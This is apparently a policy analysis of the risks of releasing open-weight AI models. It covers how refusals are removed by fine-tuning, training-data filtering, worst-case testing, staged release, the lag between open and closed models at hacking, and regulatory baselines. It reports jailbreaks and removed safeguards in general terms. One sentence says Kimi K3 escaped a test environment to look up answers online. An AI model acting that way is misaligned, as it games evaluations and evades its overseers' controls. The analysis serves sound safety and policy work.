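In 2023, when open models were much weaker, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had already pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a published model has no "undo" function. The developer can offer a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit a flaw will keep the old one.

Open-source software has the same problem, yet openness usually makes software safer, because outsiders find bugs and most users want the fixes. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to highly capable models. Flaws in a model are slow and expensive to investigate and often have no simple fix, while an attacker with the weights can switch off the safeguards and add new abilities. They concluded that some models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to publish once society had better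 defences.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the argument to models that people could already download, writing that publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI's tests suggest that the safeguards that remain in the downloaded weights do little. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by retrying the task a few times.

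The argument for waiting holds even if closed models sometimes leak, because a model that is kept closed may never leak. Researchers and businesses do have to go without the model in the meantime. But if a developer publishes the weights today and learns in six months that the model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do very little to prevent that use.

A released model can become less dangerous over time, even though it stays available permanently. Software companies can fix the flaws a particular model can find, so attackers may have little use for it after a few years. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, even though existing copies still work. But instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date the way a list of software flaws does, so irreversibility matters most for biology.

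### Why trained refusals come off

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. A much shorter stage later teaches it to refuse certain requests, but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the result as a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

Someone who has the weights can therefore add another short stage of training with the opposite aim. This training only has to stop the model from refusing, since the model can already do chemistry and programming. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI did this to its own model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. The company rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and the copy did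 as well as before on tests of general ability. Other people soon did the same. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release.

Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The defence quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn that standard tests often miss this kind of damage, so a company that adapts a model for its own use may not realise it has removed some of the protection.

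Researchers have been trying for years to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders attack these methods, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. A developer can also supply a separate program that filters requests and answers, but anyone running the model can choose not to use it.

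### A planned release and a leak of the same model

Anyone who finds a closed model's leaked weights on BitTorrent can remove its refusals in the same way, and the developer can't recall those copies either. But a developer that plans to publish the weights knows the public will get them, and can prepare the model before release.

Closed developers have less reason to do so. Vetted biologists and security workers want a model that knows their subject thoroughly, and the provider relies on its filters to keep that knowledge from other people. Those filters run on the company's servers, so they don't protect weights that leak. The leaked weights could even come from an internal version that never had working refusals. OpenAI, for example, had a "helpful-only" version of its closed model o3, which Wallace and colleagues used for comparison.

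| | Prepared release | Leak of a closed model | Closed model that never leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the public get the weights? | Certainly | Only if security fails | No |
| Dangerous knowledge in the weights | The developer can leave some of it out | Probably all still there | Probably all there, behind the service's filters |
| Testing what attackers could do with the weights | Before release | Possibly never done | At any time, and again as methods improve |
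| If a serious flaw appears | The developer can improve only later models | The developer can improve only later models | The developer can repair or withdraw the model |

Developers can prepare for an open-weight release in three main ways: by removing dangerous material from the training data, testing what an attacker could do with the weights, and releasing the model in stages.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

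A model can't reveal something it never learned, and teaching it that knowledge through fine-tuning takes more effort than removing a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. To filter the training data, they first searched every document for terms related to biological weapons. More than 90% of the documents passed. A small language model then checked the rest, so that ordinary biology stayed in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main dataset.

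The effect of the filtering was measured with expert-written questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as an unfiltered model on tests of other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of the kind of material they had removed. The models still resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

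Ten thousand steps is not much for a serious attacker, however. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $100, and a run ten times as long would cost about $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

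Another, easier way to supply the missing knowledge is to give the model something to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers with the help of another AI model. The filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. This is a fair point about a single fact, but less so about a plan that draws on a hundred papers, which a novice might not know how to find or combine. Human experts search for answers in their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows the subject may have the same advantage over a filtered one. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

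The experiment used small models that were weak for their size and measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. The evidence from a stronger model is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for harmful content and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two did about equally well on biology. This may only show that halving is not enough, since a fact that appears in ten documents still appears in five after half are removed.

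O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject. Filtering also doesn't seem to work against behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abuse, and for the same reason it is unlikely to do much about fraud.

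### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

Hacking ability is hard to filter out because a model that is good at writing software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

Before launching Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to keep the model from extending what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot also trained a version with this material left in, and ran both on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

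| Model | Share of tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts did what Moonshot wanted in one respect, since they left K3.1 Pro behind an open rival it would otherwise have beaten. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model presumably kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. The 81% also describes the model as Moonshot released it, and an attacker could fine-tune that model on the missing material. Much of this material is probably easier to get than data on pathogens, because security researchers publish much of their work.

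The benefit may therefore be modest and temporary. But by Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro lost little ability in ordinary programming, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

### Testing the worst case

A developer can also find out before release what an attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues tested this by trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. An ordinary safety test, which checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, reveals little about this risk because an attacker will remove the refusals.

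After removing the refusals, the researchers trained one copy of the model on biology and taught it to use a web browser better. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions. The biology copy improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could look things up, but it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and did about as well as o3 on average across four outside tests.

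The hacking copy barely improved. It often failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. In simulated computer networks, it never completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

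This test gave OpenAI much better evidence than counting refusals would have, but it can only establish a minimum for how dangerous the model could become, because someone else may find a better attack. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and suggest that restoring the filtered biology documents might have made the model more dangerous. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test every few months and tighten the safeguards if the results get worse. OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss using the methods available in mid-2025, but attackers can use methods invented later.

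Comparing each new model with existing open ones can also make every release look harmless while the series moves steadily towards a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models or model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of what an attacker could do by modifying the model. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it. But Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests, so the public had no such results by which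 to judge their safety.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a limited group or as a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Seger and colleagues recommended this approach in 2023. The developer can watch how people use the model, and fix or abandon it while that is still possible.

Kimi K3 shows both the value and the limits of testing a model before its weights are released. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation that UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, carried out before the weights came out. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports their finding that the model's safeguards did not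 stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot published the weights after the evaluation.

Eleven days gave the public some warning about what the model would do, but little time to discover problems. Constantin writes that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up the answers online. Moonshot left a similarly short gap for K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available, less than two weeks after the hosted launch.

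A hosted trial can also understate misuse, because criminals who know that the weights will be released have a good reason to wait. Developers could learn more by letting customers fine-tune the model during the trial. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer would then want few restrictions on the training data, so that it could see realistic misuse while it could still cut off users' access. This would mean tolerating some harm during the trial.

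Other arrangements offer some of the benefits of open weights. A developer can publish most of a model but keep some of its layers on a server, so nobody can run it without the developer's cooperation. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and constant communication with the server makes the model slow. Developers might also be able to tie a model to particular secure chips, but Casper and colleagues doubt this would be useful beyond a few special cases.

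### What developers still cannot do

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open problems, several of which affect whether any of these preparations can be relied on. Nobody knows how to predict whether a model will develop a dangerous ability by combining harmless facts that a filter would leave in. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate attack skills from defence skills in computer security. Researchers have mostly tested safeguards against fine-tuning, but people can also alter a model by merging it with another or deleting some of its weights.

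Developers also find it hard to learn what happens to a model after release. They can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but the marks tested so far can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning or merging. A developer may therefore never find out that criminals are using a version of its model, let alone which safeguards failed.

### Comparing a prepared release with a possible leak

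A leak can be worse than a prepared release, because the leaked weights will often differ from the ones a developer would have prepared for release. If an unfiltered closed model that can guide someone through making a pathogen leaked onto BitTorrent, it would be more dangerous than an open model that never learned how.

However, the leak might not happen. Suppose again that a closed model has a 5% chance of leaking publicly in a given year. Leaving aside misuse of the hosted service, keeping the model closed for that year would do less expected harm than publishing a prepared version, unless a leak would do more than twenty times as much harm as the prepared version. Over three years, the chance of a leak rises to about 14%, and that threshold falls to about seven times.

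In biology, good filtering might conceivably make a sevenfold difference to harm, if the results from small models hold for large ones and attackers can't easily supply the missing knowledge. In hacking it probably would not. Moonshot's filtering reduced its model's score by about a tenth, and although a test score doesn't measure harm, nothing suggests that the unfiltered version would have been seven times as harmful. The developer of a closed model that stays private can also still correct a mistake that nobody anticipated, which no preparation before an open release makes possible.

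Closed developers could make their models less dangerous if the weights were stolen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a closed model and keep it in a separate database, which the model would consult only for trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would not get that knowledge, and the company could still repair or withdraw its hosted service.

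## When an open model soon matches a closed one

Premise 2 also covers imitation, in which another developer trains a model with similar abilities and publishes its weights. A particular closed model may never leak, but imitation happens regularly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 2026) reported that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) without human help. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because of a similar ability.

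Even if open models always catch up with closed ones within months, the benefit of keeping weights closed depends on how much a release would add to the risk from what people can already do.

### What counts as marginal risk

In 2024, NTIA defined marginal risk as the risk that widely available weights add. To count, the risk must exceed the risk from the same kind of model kept closed. It must also exceed the risk from search engines and other existing technology, and from AI models too small to count as dual-use foundation models. Finally, it must go beyond the risk from weights that people can already download, because a government can't take those back.

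These conditions stop a regulator from blaming open models for harm that would happen anyway, such as scam messages that a hosted chatbot would also write.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst starts with a specific threat, such as a criminal who uses a model to find flaws in company software. The analyst then establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences cope. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make things worse and asks how hard it would be to defend against the extra harm. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. The procedure also considers how defenders respond, which goes beyond NTIA's focus on which risks to subtract.

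Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the procedure to AI that finds software flaws and concluded that open models added little risk at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But the open models of early 2024 could do far less than GLM-5.3.

### Measuring the lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in computer security, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten.

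Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best closed models at hacking.

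AISI put the lag at four to seven months, although V4-Pro's result on the network suggests a longer one. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra runs would be of little use if the model got stuck at the same point each time. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ.

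AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. It also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

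### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 did not repeat that jump. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models ran code of their choosing, the most serious kind of exploit, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

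On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

A model can score far below another and be only a few months behind it. K3 came out just three months after Mythos Preview, so a model four to seven months behind would have been well short of Mythos Preview at that point. The measured gap is also larger than it would be for a criminal, because the institutes had switched off the American models' extra safeguards. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

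GLM-5.3 was a better test of whether open models would catch up with the April jump. Z.AI had let it practise hacking in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

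Open models did less well in other tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability that their research organisation, Epoch AI, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct exploits. Their result suggests that the April jump delayed the open models by months, not years.

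### Did GLM-5.3 add risk?

GLM-5.3 appears to have added risk compared with well-guarded closed models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and none of those techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, but government testers at CAISI reported much the same about the earlier GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The added risk is smaller compared with a hosted model whose safeguards an attacker can break for a few dollars.

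It is harder to say how much GLM-5.3 added to what people could do without AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers can already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos find. But an attacker must also turn a flaw into a working exploit. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on Firefox, whose developers publish repaired code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the repair to see what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but Anthropic notes that there were few of them. GLM-5.3 therefore mainly lets more people do it, and lets each of them do it more often.

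GLM-5.3 was also more capable than the open-weight models people already had. Lee and Barry still ranked it first among open-weight models in mid-October. It therefore probably met all three of NTIA's conditions when Z.AI published it. An equally capable model released a month later would not have met all three, because people could already download GLM-5.3.

Firefox's developers could defend users by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, or by using GLM-5.3 to look for flaws themselves. Organisations that update their software slowly have fewer options. The test results show what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, but not how much harm anyone has done with it.

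### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a general index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its measurements, includes a further result on assembling furniture from photographs.

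| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
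| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release, general ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo on release, general ability | 175 days |

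Some of the spread comes from testing different skills, but the pattern is unclear. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed models at hacking than overall, while Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show the opposite.

Open models tend to take longer to match closed ones on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident because the questions are online, and the model then scores better than it would on a new problem. An attacker usually faces an unfamiliar system, so the lags on private benchmarks may be the better guide. But private benchmarks may also test different skills, in which case training on public questions explains only part of the difference in lags.

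The measured lag can also change with the closed model chosen for comparison. Closed models improve in jumps, and an open model often scores somewhere between two of them. In a discussion under the LessWrong post, a reader matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got a lag of five months. Matching it with the older Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro gave eight or nine months. Tests also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. By the consultancy SemiAnalysis's measure, DeepSeek V3 came within about a point and a half of GPT-4o in late 2024, but both scored above 94 out of 100, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

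The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because it was still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. If Lee and Barry counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release, part of their six to seven months is time that passed after that release.

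Raschka counts only closed models that anyone can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders, however, care about the time between when they get access to a closed model and when attackers get an equally good open one. For Mythos Preview, that period started in April, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access.

Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they matched frontier models within a year.

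### How much of the catching-up is distillation?

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to give similar answers. This is efficient because the answers often include worked solutions that would be expensive to get from human experts. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights and still needs a capable model of its own to start from. But if distillation works well, selling access to a closed model helps competitors reproduce it, even if the company keeps the weights secure.

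In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren reports that others doubted distillation was the main reason for K3's success. They included Dean Ball, whose employer, OpenAI, has an obvious interest in blaming distillation, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought changes in how developers train models were making distillation less important.

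The timing gives the doubters some support. Kratsios named Anthropic's Fable as a source, but Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to fine-tune a model on Fable's answers, but probably not to build most of its abilities from them. Moonshot could have spent longer distilling older models.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little on the subject. This is plausible, but Moonshot may simply not have trained K3 much on hacking. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3, announced about four weeks after K3's launch, to find flaws through practice. GLM-5.3's results suggest that a model can learn these skills without copying a closed model, although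 Z.AI may have used distillation as well.

Closed companies can check customers' identities and ban those who collect answers in bulk, but this will lengthen the lag much only if open models catch up largely through distillation. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert wrote that closed companies might also pull away by training their models directly on feedback from users, which the developer of a downloaded model mostly doesn't receive.

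Whatever method the imitator uses, its model becomes widely available only if it publishes the weights, and it may choose not to. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max only through an API. Imitation is therefore good evidence that a closed model's abilities will soon reach the public. But because they reach the public when the imitator deliberately releases its weights, imitation does little to show that deliberate release adds no risk.

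### Two conclusions from a short lag

Some people conclude from the short lag that governments should put less effort into stopping dangerous abilities from spreading and more into preparing for them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued this in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Once one company has developed an ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, and more and more people can afford to do so. Preventing this indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and software. Toner called the interval before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argued that society should use it to strengthen its defences.

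Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model often doesn't have enough information to distinguish a scam email from a legitimate one, but an email provider can see that the sender has written to thousands of strangers.

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave similar advice, urging organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious people, and agreed with them.

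The months after Mythos Preview show what defenders can do with a buffer. Organisations with early access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to Mozilla's better methods of using AI, rather than to the model alone.

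The same evidence supports the opposite conclusion, that a delay of a few months is worth protecting. Defenders had a head start only because Anthropic kept the weights closed. If it had published them on 7 April, attackers could have begun looking for the same flaws that day. So Toner's argument is a reason not to rely on closed weights forever, but it does not imply that a developer should publish its best model immediately.

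Defenders still need a head start after a developer patches a flaw, because users have to install the patch. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also built exploits from eight of 21 Windows kernel patches, and these gave an ordinary user's account full control of the computer. An open model that can do this makes delays in installing patches more dangerous.

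In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot. A large software company can protect many people with one update, but only if they install it, and a hospital may depend on machines it can't easily take offline to update.

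A five-month buffer is therefore fairly long for a browser, short for a hospital and very short for biology, where developing a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks can take years. AISI says its results on hacking do not support conclusions about other abilities, so the buffer in biology may also differ in length.

The time a single developer would gain by holding back its weights depends on when another developer would publish an equally good model, which the lag also does not measure. If Z.AI kept to its two-week delay, GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, and no open-weight model better at hacking had appeared by mid-October. Keeping GLM-5.3 closed would then have given defenders at least seven more weeks. By contrast, if Amazon had kept Ergo closed in December, the public would have lost little general ability, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead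 by about three months.

### Ten small increases

An example shows why Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the total risk as well as what each release adds. Suppose a regulator permits any release that adds less than five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic cyber attack in a given year, compared with the risk from existing open models. If ten successive releases each add three points, all of them pass the test and the total risk rises by thirty points.

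This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the regulator had compared each new model with the original baseline, it would have stopped the second release, which brought the total to six points. Rules that compare a new model with the best existing open one have the same weakness.

Simultaneous releases cause a similar problem. If two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly argue that its own release made no difference because the other model was available anyway. But the public would not have had the dangerous capabilities if neither developer had published.

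NTIA's third condition uses the moving baseline, but the agency warned that this approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive too late. Letting outsiders test closed models can provide earlier evidence of what open models may soon be able to do. Anyone who had seen what Mythos Preview could do in April, for example, had good reason to expect an open model with similar abilities before long.

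A fixed baseline would only partly solve the problem. After the ten releases, an eleventh model that added no risk would still fail, because the regulator would be counting thirty points of risk that other developers created. The regulator would do better to keep a running total of risk and check whether defenders are reducing it as fast as new releases increase it.

The total of thirty points assumes that defenders do nothing. If they remove half of the accumulated extra risk between one release and the next, the total never reaches six points. If they remove only a tenth each time, it reaches about 19.5 after the tenth release. The cumulative danger, like the value of a buffer, therefore depends on how much defenders get done before the next model arrives. In hacking, AISI's figures suggest that defenders had less time in 2026 than in 2025.

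## How regulators draw the line

The European and American rules that mention open weights mostly treat publication as a reason to demand less, either from the developer who publishes a model or from companies whose closed models are no better than the published one. Step 4 of the argument concludes that rules should not depend on whether a model is open, but if lawmakers simply stopped distinguishing between open and closed models, some open developers would face stricter rules than they do now.

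### Exemptions that depend on the licence

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties can depend on the licence it chooses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on them. The Act exempts developers from this requirement if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, although they still need a policy for complying with copyright law.

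Of the two identical files described earlier, the one under the MIT licence would qualify for the exemption, while the other probably wouldn't, because its licence restricts use. Whether a file is exempt makes little difference to misuse, since documentation requirements don't stop anybody from running it. The exemption makes more sense as a reward for letting other people build on a model freely.

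A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Developers of these models who sign the code commit to assessing risks, putting safeguards in place and reporting serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The EU's powers to enforce the Act's rules for such models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). EU law therefore treats the two files alike once a model poses systemic risk, as premise 1 recommends.

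### Exemptions that depend on what people can download

Companies that sign the code also commit to protecting models with systemic risk against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are "publicly available for download", whatever that other model's licence. The exemption applies the idea of marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when anyone can download a more capable one.

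In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration took a similar approach to exports. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, explains that the new rule created a category of controlled goods, ECCN 4E091, covering the weights of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. A company would need a licence to send these weights abroad, except to firms based in approved countries. The government would usually refuse the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, believed no model yet met the criteria.

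The rule covered neither published weights nor any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. A company could also train a published model further and export the result without publishing it, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that this left most open development outside controls meant to slow China down. The objection is fair, since a Chinese company could not buy the weights of a large closed model but could download an open one of any size. But export licensing cannot control a file once it is on the internet, so the only way to close this gap would have been to stop American developers from publishing weights.

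A bigger weakness was that the rule compared models by the number of operations used in training rather than by what they could do. Suppose the largest open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Every closed model below that figure would be exempt from the controls, even if better methods had made it far more capable than the open one. If instead an open developer matched the best closed models using only 5 × 10^25 operations, no closed model would be exempt, although anybody could already download something just as good.

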